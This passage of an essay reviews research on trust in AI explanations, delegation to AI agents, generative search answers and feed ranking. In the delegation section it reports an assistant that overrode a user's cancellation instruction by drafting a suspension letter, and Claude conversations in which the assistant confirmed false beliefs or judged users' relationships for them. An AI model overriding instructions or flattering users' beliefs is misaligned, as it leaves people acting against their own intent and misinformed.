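In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people work with an AI that was about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as deciding whether a review was positive. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

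In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues had thirty people use a system that recommended food. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got sentences that sounded like reasons but contained no information. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The groups were small, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

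References can have a similar effect. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, describe a large experiment in which adding links to AI search answers increased people's trust, even when the links were wrong or invented. The effect was stronger among people with less education. They also cite evidence that highlighting how confident the AI is in its claims reduces over-reliance without slowing people down. Readers can use this information to decide which claims to check, whereas a link beside every claim mostly gives the impression that somebody has already checked them.

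Controls can increase trust too. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about a TikTok-like app with unusually detailed settings. Users could move sliders to set how much their age, searches, clicks, stated interests or friends influenced the feed. An icon on each video showed which kind of data had contributed most, and a diary recorded how users' actions had changed what they saw. On a five-point scale, participants rated their usual apps 2.95 for transparency and 2.77 for control, and the new design 4.63 and 4.51.

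The new design was a mock-up with no working recommender, so moving a slider did not change what the system recommended. Interviewers asked people to imagine using such an app, so nobody was fooled. But the ratings show that people can report a strong sense of control based on how the controls look. Some participants said that just knowing the settings existed made them trust the platform more, even if they never used them. One said that having so many controls made her think less about whether companies were selling her data and more about how to adjust her feed.

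The interviews also show that giving users no explanation isn't a good alternative, because they invent their own. Thirteen participants had worked out theories of how their feeds chose content, and seven suspected that apps were listening to their conversations with friends.

### Real causes and plausible stories

A recommender's explanation, like a person's, can fit a choice perfectly and have nothing to do with how it was made. The trace that Heylighen wanted the global brain to keep would avoid this, at least in principle. A sensible reason written after the ranking is finished is a much weaker explanation, though it may look identical to the trace on the screen.

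One way to tell them apart is to change the stated cause and see whether the order changes. X and Y are the two invented posts from the feed formula. Predicted comments and predicted shares each contributed 0.30 to Y's score.

| What the formula counts | Score of X | Score of Y | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes, comments and shares | 0.36 | 0.68 | Y |
| Likes and shares | 0.30 | 0.38 | Y |
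| Likes and comments | 0.26 | 0.38 | Y |
| Likes only | 0.20 | 0.08 | X |

The label "we think you will comment on this" would be true and would refer to one of the two largest contributions. But a user who set the weight on comments to zero would still see Y first. She needs to know that comments and shares together outweighed her preference for X. The label "because you follow politics" might describe both her and the post accurately even if the formula never used that information. Removing the information would then leave the ranking unchanged, which would show that the label didn't explain it.

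Users can rarely run this test themselves, because they would need sliders connected to the real system or access to the company's secret formula. EU rules now require platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders, but a general list doesn't show why one post came before another. Commercial secrecy therefore keeps explanations from users and prevents them from checking the ones companies choose to give.

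Users may not need to know the whole ranking formula, as long as they know which interests influence the ranking. In *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, Calvo, Peters and colleagues argue that a technology compromises its users' autonomy when they aren't told how it uses their behaviour and personal information, especially if knowing would have changed their choices.

Someone still has to verify that the disclosure is true. Goertzel raised this problem in H+ Magazine through the writer David Brin's idea of "sousveillance", in which ordinary people can watch the governments and companies that watch them. He noted that Google's users could not observe the company as it observed them. Heylighen thought sousveillance was a step in a good direction, but admitted he hadn't thought it through. One practical version would let independent auditors rerun a ranking with the stated cause removed.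 The company could keep its formula secret from marketers who would exploit it, and users would have some assurance that the reasons they were shown were the real ones.

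## Experiments, surveys and usage data: letting a machine choose

Companies now sell shopping agents of the kind Heylighen imagined in 2007. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for the company's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

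Millions of people now have the option of not choosing, though opening an account doesn't show how many decisions someone hands over. Heylighen counted that option as a gain in freedom, and Dworkin and Sunstein gave good reasons for wanting it. Experiments can show how much people want it and what happens to their choices when they take it.

### What people pay to keep a decision

People often refuse to delegate because they expect the other person to do worse. To find out whether they also value control for its own sake, researchers have to separate the two motives. Bartling, Fehr and Herz did this in a two-stage experiment with Swiss participants (*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, 2014), and Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux later repeated it in France and Japan (*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, 2020).

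In the first stage, a player called the principal can keep control of a risky project or give control to another player, the agent. Whoever has control picks the project and chooses an effort level, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Effort costs points. The principal also states the minimum effort the agent must make for her to hand over control. At that level, keeping control and delegating should be worth the same to her.

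In one version, the principal's project earns her 220 points if it succeeds and 100 if it fails. An effort of E gives an E% chance of success and costs 0.01E² points. If she cares only about her average payment, her best effort is 60, which earns her 136 points (100 + 0.6 × 120 − 36). If she gives an agent control, he picks a project that earns her 190 points if it succeeds and 100 if it fails, and he pays for the effort himself. An effort of 40 from him would therefore also earn her 136 points (100 + 0.4 × 90). If she insists on at least 70, which would earn her 163 points, she is willing to turn down offers worth almost 27 points more than she can make by herself.

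In the second stage, each principal states how much she values the two lotteries that her own answers created, now with no decision attached. This corrects for her attitude to risk. The Swiss participants valued the lottery from delegating 27 points more on average than the one from keeping control, although they had treated the two as equal when deciding whether to keep control. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) closely reproduced this result in *The intrinsic value of decision rights* and found that teams valued control about as much as individuals did.

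Ferreira and colleagues also replaced the human agent with a simple computer program. Someone who dislikes being subject to other people's decisions, or who enjoys having power over others, has less reason to keep control when the alternative is a program. But participants still valued control at about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. The researchers conclude that people mainly wanted to carry out their own decisions. Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design, found that independence from other people did matter, so the motive is still uncertain. Whatever the motive, people in these experiments didn't value control less when the delegate was a machine.

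A simpler experiment found a similar preference. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people choose between winning money if they answered a quiz question correctly and winning it if a partner answered a different one correctly. Participants had already estimated both chances. Going by those estimates, they should have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent. On average, they were willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings to stay in control.

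People varied widely around the average. In the 2012 draft of *The Control Premium*, where the prize was $20, the most common premium was zero. More than a quarter of participants would pay for control, and some would pay to avoid it. This fits Heylighen's view that people want different amounts of freedom.

People will even pay to make a choice that expresses nothing about them. In *The Intrinsic Value of Control* (2016), Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot asked 26 people to guess which of two coloured shapes would win them £10. The outcome was random, so a guess was worth £5 on average, and participants correctly estimated that they guessed right about half the time. They could instead hand each guess to an adviser whose success rate and fee they could see.

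Delegating was the better-paying option in half of the rounds, but participants did it in only 30 per cent. They guessed for themselves in 42 per cent of the rounds where the adviser offered better value, and delegated in 3 per cent of those where the adviser offered worse. An adviser had to be worth about £7.50 before the average participant was as likely to delegate as not. The results were much the same when participants were trying to avoid losing £10. A year earlier, the co-author Sunstein had defended the choice not to choose. This study seems to show that people can be reluctant to make that choice, although some participants may simply have disliked paying a fee.

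These experiments count against the idea that not having to choose is a pure gain. A system that decides without asking takes away something people will pay to keep, even if it decides well. But guessing between two shapes takes seconds, so the experiments left out the time and worry that delegation saves on a task like comparing insurance policies, which can take an evening. Someone who values control at a tenth of what is at stake may still be glad to let a system choose their insurance.

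### Better results without a human check

Many people would like the machine to do the work and leave them to approve the result. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested this with 243 people who bargained in groups of three over coloured chips. Each chip was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games with help from the same AI, which bargained better than people did and had a different role in each game. As an adviser it suggested offers, as a coach it commented on offers the player had drafted, and as a delegate it made offers by itself.

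More participants preferred the adviser (44 per cent) than the delegate (19 per cent), yet groups gained significantly more only when they had access to the delegate. The AI's offers created more value than people's own offers in every game, but players with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored them. Players bargaining without help gained 21.6 per cent more when other players used a delegate, so the delegates didn't exploit them.

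The participants who preferred the adviser weren't necessarily mistaken, because they may have valued control more than the extra earnings, like the people in the quiz experiment. Zhu and colleagues also report that players altered the AI's offers to fit cautious social norms. The game gave them no points for this, but in a real negotiation a person may know that a colleague would resent a profitable trade.

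Still, the result weakens the case for the compromise, because the check that people wanted removed most of the benefit. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) also observes that users who have to inspect every decision lose the efficiency they wanted from delegating. People may get as much freedom as they want, as Heylighen promised, but those who want to approve everything will have to do much of the work themselves.

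### What people say they would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Its 45 scenarios covered nine areas of life, such as travel, money and mental health. Each person judged one scenario from each area, so about 58 people judged each scenario.

Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than matters of health or work. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money. They wanted less automation when they thought it would make the task less fulfilling. In their written answers, many were happy for AI to do much of the work as long as a person stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say.

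These people were mostly imagining an agent. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer science students use a real one, the open-source program OpenClaw, for five everyday tasks. When the task was to write and send an email to a professor from a test account, students rated their trust in the agent at 3.10 out of 5, the lowest of the five tasks, and their wish for it to ask before acting at 4.65. Their trust didn't fall in the same way when the agent checked which version of a final assignment to submit, where the stakes were higher but the students could verify the answer.

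Some students were unhappy even when they thought the agent had done the task successfully. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning regret that the agent did something the user wouldn't have authorised, whether or not it made a mistake. The group was small, and students who were new to agents may mind less as they get used to them. But their reaction shows why a good result isn't enough to justify an agent's action, since an email, for example, goes out in the student's name and the student can't take it back.

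The wish for a final say supports Heylighen, because it suggests that people will limit what they hand over. However, surveys like these measure what people want and how much control they feel they have, and Goertzel doubted that such feelings prove much. *AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found in a nationally representative American sample that users who felt better able to shape an AI's answers also felt more in control and reported that AI had made them more capable. These are all self-reports, and users would give the same answers if their feeling of control came from a well-designed interface, as it did with the sliders on the mock video app.

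People can have the final say and still not carry out their own decision. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied assistants that override a user's new instruction based on what they have learned about the user. In an experiment with 360 people, the assistant was instructed to cancel an arrangement, but for some participants it wrote a letter that only suspended the arrangement. Three-quarters of those participants sent the letter, including 11 who said they still intended to cancel.

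The others may have decided that suspension was better, and perhaps it was. But the 11 had full authority over the letter and used it to do something they didn't intend. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction instead, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent carried out the cancellation. It is annoying when an assistant argues, but the user at least learns that there is something to decide.

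### What agents choose for people

An agent that follows its instructions can still choose differently from its user. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) at Columbia Business School measured two ways the choices might differ, which were distinctiveness (how unusual a person's choices are compared with everyone else's) and diversity (how varied one person's choices are).

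The first study by Matz and her co-authors used about 110,000 Facebook pages that 1,000 American users had followed between 2007 and 2012. For each user, the researchers paired 100 of these pages at random and asked GPT-4o which page in each pair the user should follow next. A generic agent saw only the pages' names. A personalised agent also saw the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile that GPT-4o had written from their status updates. Removing unusable answers left 42,003 pairs to analyse. For comparison, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random, which gave a fair sample of the user's tastes because the user had followed both.

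They measured distinctiveness by how few people followed the chosen pages. In their data, 12,353 people followed the rapper Eminem and 69 followed the singer Edith Piaf, so an agent that kept choosing pages like Eminem's would lower the score. They measured diversity in two ways. Topical diversity is how evenly the choices are spread over categories such as music and sport:

topical diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k

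Here pᵢ is the share of choices in category i, and k is the number of categories. With four categories, the score is 1 if the choices are spread evenly, 0.68 if 70 per cent are in one category and 10 per cent in each of the others, and 0 if all are in one category. Psychological diversity is how much the typical personality of a page's followers varies from one choice to the next.

In the second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. Agents using GPT-5 mini then picked the same number from the same catalogue. The personalised agent worked from a summary of the participant's past conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows how the agents' choices differed from people's own in the two studies, on a scale where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

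| Measure | Generic agent, Facebook | Personalised agent, Facebook | Generic agent, catalogue | Personalised agent, catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | no clear difference |
| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent made people's choices more alike in both studies, and the effect was very large for films, books and podcasts. Personalisation mostly removed this effect, and in the catalogue the personalised agent's choices were even more unusual than people's own. But it narrowed the range of each person's choices, clearly on Facebook and on one of the two measures in the catalogue. An agent that keeps choosing what is most typical of a person will leave out what they like only occasionally.

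Whether this makes anyone less free depends on what they wanted. Many people would enjoy a popular film, and a narrower selection might even suit some of them better, but nobody asked the participants whether they liked the agents' choices. It is more worrying that people who made unusual or varied choices were generally no more likely than others to get such choices from their personalised agents. Agents matched people's tastes better in this respect when they were given the person's earlier choices from the same catalogue, but that information also made their selections narrower.

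Some participants saw the catalogue in random order, and others saw it ordered by a generic or a personalised AI. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were, though it may have affected which films they picked, as position does in the experiments on search results. People who browsed the whole catalogue for their own pleasure kept their usual breadth of taste however the AI arranged it, but they lost some of it when a personalised agent chose for them.

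### What people ask Claude to decide

Laboratory tasks leave out the decisions that matter most to people, such as whether to end a relationship. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such decisions in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Claude models classified the conversations so that nobody had to read them.

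The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower the user in one of three ways. Claude might confirm a false belief, such as that the government is spying on the user. It might make moral judgments for the user, such as by declaring a partner toxic. Or it might take over actions that express the user's values, such as writing every message in a courtship. They call this disempowerment potential because a transcript seldom shows what the user really values or what happened next.

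Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort a user's beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did roughly 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. These numbers are approximate. When Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier with human raters, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of theirs, but one level is a large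 difference on a four-level scale.

In most of these conversations, users delegated willingly. They asked what they should say, whether they were in the wrong and what to do next, and they often accepted the answer without argument. Heylighen would see them as people who wanted to choose less. Some regretted delegating. About one conversation in 5,600 contained evidence that the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. One complaint was "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always tell the assistant.

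Evidence that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it was more common, appearing in about one conversation in 2,100. Most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret. If surveyed, they would presumably have said that Claude had helped them see clearly. Goertzel feared something close to this, although Claude mostly encouraged beliefs that users had brought to the conversation.

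Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This has at least two possible explanations. People may enjoy being told they are right and only later discover the harm. Or, as Sharma et al. acknowledge, they may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case the assistant is giving them what they want. Ratings given on the spot can't separate these explanations, but asking the same users again six months later would help.

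The ratings matter beyond the conversation because companies train their assistants on people's preferences between answers. The researchers found that even a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes ranked the more disempowering one higher. Moderate and severe cases became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unknown, but may be a change in which users left ratings.

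Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to people, not by what they are able to do, so their count leaves out the loss of ability itself. They don't think someone who relies on satellite navigation is worse off for being unable to steer by the stars, and few people would disagree. But by the same definition, someone who can no longer write a difficult letter isn't disempowered as long as the assistant writes what she would have wanted, even though she may no longer be able to tell whether it has.

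### Which decisions lose most

*Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at Spotify, places decisions on a delegation spectrum according to whether people can say in advance what they want, whether anyone can check the result against objective criteria, and how serious a mistake would be. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

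| Decision | Can people say what they want? | Can anyone check the result? | Stakes | How far to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering printer paper | Yes | Yes | Low | Fully |
| Booking a nonstop return flight under $500 | Yes | Yes | Low | Mostly |
| Choosing family health insurance | Partly | Partly | High | Medium to high |
| Choosing what to watch tonight | Hardly | Hardly | Low | A little |
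| Choosing a sister's birthday present | Hardly | Hardly | Medium | A little |
| Planning a honeymoon | Hardly | Hardly | High | Very little |

Abdollahpouri and colleagues would delegate more of the choice of health insurance than of the choice of a film, even though bad insurance can cost thousands and a bad film only wastes an evening. This is because a family can list most of what it needs from a policy, while people often find out what they want to watch by looking at what is on.

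Heylighen's claim is right for printer paper. The buyer gives up a choice she never enjoyed, and the worst likely result is that she pays a little too much because the shop has influenced her agent. She can still gain a great deal by letting an agent choose her insurance, but she can't easily check whether it earns a commission. The Spotify researchers warn that sellers may hide paid influence in the data that agents read.

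The spectrum doesn't account for actions that affect other people. The students trusted their agent least with a short email to a professor, though by the spectrum's criteria this looks easy to delegate, since the student knows what the email should say and can check it. Many of the regrets in the Claude conversations were also about messages. Wheeler's respondents were relatively willing to delegate communication, perhaps because they were thinking of routine replies. Someone who gets a love letter wants to know what the sender feels, and they can't learn that from even a perfect draft if the sender never worked it out.

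People could lose the most by delegating decisions where they form their preferences by choosing. A woman looking for a dress for a friend's wedding may try on six before she knows what she likes. If an agent buys one that she is happy with, she saves an afternoon and loses very little. If agents have bought all her clothes since she was a teenager, she may never have developed a taste of her own for the agents to follow. Many people don't care about clothes and would be glad not to choose them, so the decisions worth delegating vary from person to person. But people usually learn whether they care about something by choosing it for themselves a few times.

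## Search in use: what happens when one answer replaces the list

Heylighen used a search engine as his example of freedom. In the 2011 interview, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also published, he said that Google "does not provide a single answer that you have to take or leave". Many Google searches now show a single answer first. The ordered list he had in mind is usually still there, but people have to go past the answer to use it.

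### From a list to an answer

Generative search starts much like ordinary search, by retrieving pages that seem relevant to the query. A language model then combines information from them into a new text, and the system adds links to some of the pages as citations. Google calls its answers AI Overviews and shows the traditional results below them. In 2025, an overview on a desktop computer showed up to three sources unless the user asked for more, and on a phone it might show none until the user tapped a button.

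Someone reading a list of search results decides which pages to open, which parts of them matter and which to trust when they conflict. In generative search, the system does most of this before the user sees anything.

Systems differ in how much they search. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compares Google's traditional search with several generative systems on 4,706 queries. AI Overviews typically cited nine pages. A version of GPT-4o for which searching was optional typically cited none and answered from its training. It could give the capital of every country, but when asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, it answered that he was alive, a mistake that a list of that day's news would have corrected.

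### Do people still look further?

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2025. People clicked a traditional result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

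These are associations, because Google didn't choose at random which searches would get an overview. It produced overviews more often for long queries and for questions. Someone who asks how many feet are in a mile may not need a website even without an overview, while someone who types the name of a bank probably wants to visit its site. The differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the queries and for each person's habits, but two queries of the same length can have different purposes. The researchers also reconstructed the results pages by repeating the searches in April, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

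A randomised experiment has since shown that the overviews do reduce clicks. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 American Chrome users to use a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed any overview and moved the other results up. For a control group, it left Google unchanged. On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked through to outside websites 0.61 times per search when the extension hid it and 0.38 times when it didn't, so the overview cut clicks by 38 per cent. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, as we would expect if the overviews caused the difference. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8 per cent.

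Overviews at the top of the page cut clicks on each of the first three results by about half. Overviews lower down made no difference, although Google may place them there for different kinds of search. This resembles the position effect in laboratory experiments, except that people can read an overview without clicking on anything. People who saw only the list didn't go far down it either. When the extension hid an overview from the top of the page, the first three results got about four-fifths of the clicks on ranked results.

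The two groups reported equal satisfaction with Google and equal ease in finding information. More than 95 per cent of each group said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. Heylighen could argue that people who got what they needed with fewer clicks had lost nothing, but the equal satisfaction is no evidence that they wanted the overviews. The result also fits part of Goertzel's suspicion, because changing the page greatly altered what people did while hardly affecting how they felt, though it doesn't show that either group was less free.

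### The Washington Post experiment

People who click less may still learn about more subjects, since one answer can combine several pages. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post. In October and early November 2024, the newspaper randomly assigned readers to one of two versions of its site search the first time they used it. One version showed 26,639 readers a ranked list of articles, and the other showed 10,922 readers an AI answer citing up to five Post articles, above the usual list. Both versions searched the same archive.

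To measure how widely each person's reading was spread, Lee and colleagues sorted the archive into 58 topics and calculated an effective number of topics:

effective number of topics = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of a reader's consumption on topic i. A reader who splits their consumption equally among four topics scores 4. One who gives 70 per cent to a single topic and 10 per cent to each of three others scores about 2.6.

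| Average | List only | Answer above list |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per reader | 1.75 | 2.26 |
| Articles opened per search | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Articles opened per reader | 1.75 | 1.84 |
| Effective topics, counting articles and answers | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Effective topics, counting articles only | 4.58 | 4.61 |

Readers who got answers searched 29 per cent more and encountered a wider range of topics. They also had more in common with one another, as the share of readers who encountered at least one item about the most widely read topics rose from 37 to 55 per cent. This is the opposite of a filter bubble, in which algorithms give each person a narrow and separate supply of information.

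However, these gains depend on counting an answer as read once it appears on the screen. Each answer counts as much as a whole article, and its topics are the average of those in the articles it cites. An answer about interest rates that cites articles on banking, housing and Congress adds all three topics to the reader's total, even if it barely mentions housing. When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, the difference in topics was tiny and not statistically significant. Readers who got answers were slightly less likely to open something about the most widely read topics.

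The answers should not be ignored either, because people evidently read some of them. Readers who got answers spent about 22 per cent longer on each search, and the articles they opened leaned slightly towards less popular topics. But the size of the gain in topics is very uncertain. The estimate fell from 0.97 topics to 0.32 when the researchers refitted the model that sorts articles into topics, and rose to 4.22 when they estimated topics from the wording of the answers.

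The averages for individual readers also include only people with at least two opened articles or displayed answers. Because answers count, about 61 per cent of readers who got them qualified, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not necessarily these subsets. The newspaper didn't disclose exactly how it assigned readers, and the groups differed slightly beforehand, though adjusting for those differences barely changed the results.

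The extra searches are also hard to interpret. When readers got answers, they followed 22 per cent of searches with another search, compared with 10 per cent when they didn't. They may have searched again because an answer made them curious or because it didn't help. Agarwal and Sen found no change in how often people searched on Google, perhaps because people usually go to Google to find something specific and to a newspaper to browse. In both experiments, people opened fewer pages per search when they got answers.

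### Do the answers draw on more sources or fewer?

Other researchers have examined what the systems offer by sending each the same queries and comparing the results. Their conclusions seem to conflict. Aral and colleagues, who collected 2.8 million search results in 243 countries, conclude that AI search narrows what people see. Kirsten and colleagues conclude that it widens the range of sources. A third audit, *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), finds large differences between systems. The studies measured different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

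Aral and colleagues measured how much the sentences or bullet points in an AI Overview differ from one another in meaning, and did the same for the snippets under the links on a traditional results page. A language model converted each sentence, bullet point or snippet into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers calculated the average distance between these lists. Overviews scored lower on every subject, and still did when another model paraphrased a sample of about a quarter of the results to remove differences in writing style. But an answer about typhoid should stay on typhoid, and a single irrelevant snippet among ten raises a results page's score.

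Kirsten and colleagues found that, on average, 53 per cent of the websites cited by an AI Overview were missing from Google's first ten traditional results, and 27 per cent were missing from the first hundred. Someone who reads both the overview and the list therefore gains a wider range of sites, but someone who reads only the overview has exchanged one set of about ten sites for another. The different sites did not bring in more ideas. When the researchers used a language model to identify the main concepts in each result, the generative systems covered between 71 and 78 per cent of them, and the traditional results covered 78 per cent. The first five links usually covered most of the concepts.

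An answer can therefore come from less familiar sites and still contain less varied text than a list. The two audits disagree about popularity. Aral and colleagues found that overviews linked to the thousand most popular sites more often than the list did, while Kirsten and colleagues found that they did so slightly less often (34 per cent of sites, against 38 per cent for the list). The teams used different queries and rankings of popular websites, and neither tested which of these explains the disagreement.

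The choice of system matters at least as much. Huang and colleagues sent 11,000 real queries to each system. The last column of the table shows the number of different websites divided by the approximate total number of citations.

| System | Different websites cited | Citations per query | Different websites per 100 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 7,606 | 3.2 | 22 |
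| Google AI Overviews | 14,279 | 4.0 | 32 |
| Perplexity | 22,562 | 5.7 | 36 |
| Google's traditional results | 26,891 | 9.3 | 26 |

Every AI system cites fewer different websites in total than the list of search results does. But the list also has the most links, and per 100 links, AI Overviews and Perplexity cite more different sites than it does. This ratio favours systems with few citations, because a longer list has more chances to repeat a site. GPT-4o mini has the lowest ratio despite this advantage, so its range of sources is narrow on both measures. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may choose sources differently.

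Citations can also make an answer look broader than it is. Huang and colleagues split answers into single factual statements and estimated how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, social media and forums such as Reddit scored 22 percentage points lower on support than the average for the sources cited with them. A reader who sees Reddit among the sources may think the answer reflects what ordinary users say, although little of it does.

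### What happens to disagreement

A list can show that sources disagree, even to someone who only skims it. Kirsten and colleagues compared traditional and generative search on questions that had a yes, no or mixed answer. All ten traditional results agreed in only 16 per cent of cases, but the generative systems gave a plain yes or no 74 per cent of the time. A plain answer will often help the reader, because some of the ten pages are wrong. But on a disputed question, the reader may not learn that there is a dispute.

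The answer can also change from one search to the next. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, an AI Overview correctly answered no, but five minutes later it answered yes. Depending on the system, 9 to 27 per cent of answers changed in this way within five minutes. Someone who searches once can't notice the change, whereas contradictory pages in a list would have given them a reason to check.

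The wording of AI Overviews gives readers little warning that an answer may be uncertain. Huang and colleagues found that the overviews used 60 per cent fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", than a GPT model answering without a search. Using fewer may be appropriate if the search settled the question. They didn't compare the overviews with the wording of the cited pages, so they can't tell whether the overviews were more confident than their sources.

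### Breadth and control

None of these studies directly measures how much control people have over their choices. A reader who looks through ten headlines and opens one article covers few topics, but she chose the article herself. A reader who gets a summary of five articles covers more topics, but a system selected the articles and what to include from them. The second reader may well be better informed, and if we treated breadth as freedom, she would also seem freer on the measures in these studies.

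Heylighen expected people to decide for themselves between one recommendation and a list. Google largely decides which its users see first. Aral and colleagues ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025, so changes in how people search can't explain their results. In the United States, the share of queries that got an AI answer rose from 42 to 67 per cent. In the countries that already had AI answers in 2024, the share for Covid queries rose from 1 to 66 per cent, although there were only 74 such queries. The researchers link the Covid increase to a change in American government policy on misinformation, but they have no direct evidence of Google's reasons.

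Users still have some influence over whether they see an AI answer. In 2025, questions produced one 60 per cent of the time, and searches for a particular website only 12 per cent. Anyone can also scroll past an overview, so it changes the order of their options but removes none of them. This is milder than removing the list, but people who rarely scroll may not notice the difference.

The range of options could still shrink over time. Many websites depend on visits from search engines for advertising and subscription income. Across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, including those with no overview, people who saw Google as usual clicked through to outside sites about 19 per cent less than people whose overviews were hidden. If some sites close or publish less as a result, Google will have less to list and less to use in its answers. A two-week experiment can't show whether this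 will happen.

A third group in the same experiment comes closest to showing what people do when they lose the list. The extension sent its 295 members to Google's AI Mode, a conversational interface, whenever they searched. They clicked on fewer outside sites than people using ordinary Google and reported being less satisfied. Many left the study early or installed other extensions that brought back a plain page of links. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because so many people dropped out, and some may have disliked the imposed change more than the answers. Still, some people wanted the list, and getting it back took technical knowledge that many users don't have. People also tend to stay with whatever search engine their device came with, so we can't conclude that they chose the answers they get just because an alternative exists.

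A better test of control would give people an obvious switch between the answer and the list, put errors in some answers, and record who noticed and looked further. Two randomised experiments that Aral and colleagues describe cover part of this. People using AI search finished their tasks in half the time of people using traditional search and were about as accurate when the AI was right, but they tended to rely on it even when it was wrong.

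## Feeds in use: what ranking does to users, and whether they can leave it

Heylighen thought people could follow or ignore a recommender's advice. If that is true of today's platforms, people should spend about as much time on them as they want to, and should be able to turn off the ranking or go elsewhere. Researchers have tested both expectations on real accounts, often by paying people to change how they use a platform and then observing what they did after the payments stopped.

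### Screen-time limits

In the spring of 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) gave a randomly chosen 60 per cent of them an extra feature that let them set a daily time limit for any app on their phone. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. One of five groups of users could extend the limit at once, three had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the fifth couldn't extend it.

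Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78 per cent of people with the feature set limits tight enough to restrict them and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, people with the feature spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps than people without it, or 16 per cent less time. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Someone who already used these apps as much as they wanted would have had no reason to give up money to keep it.

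The researchers also paid a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, and 12 minutes a day less between three and six weeks after the payments ended. Using an app today therefore seems to make people use it more later, so a lapse of self-control affects more than that day's use.

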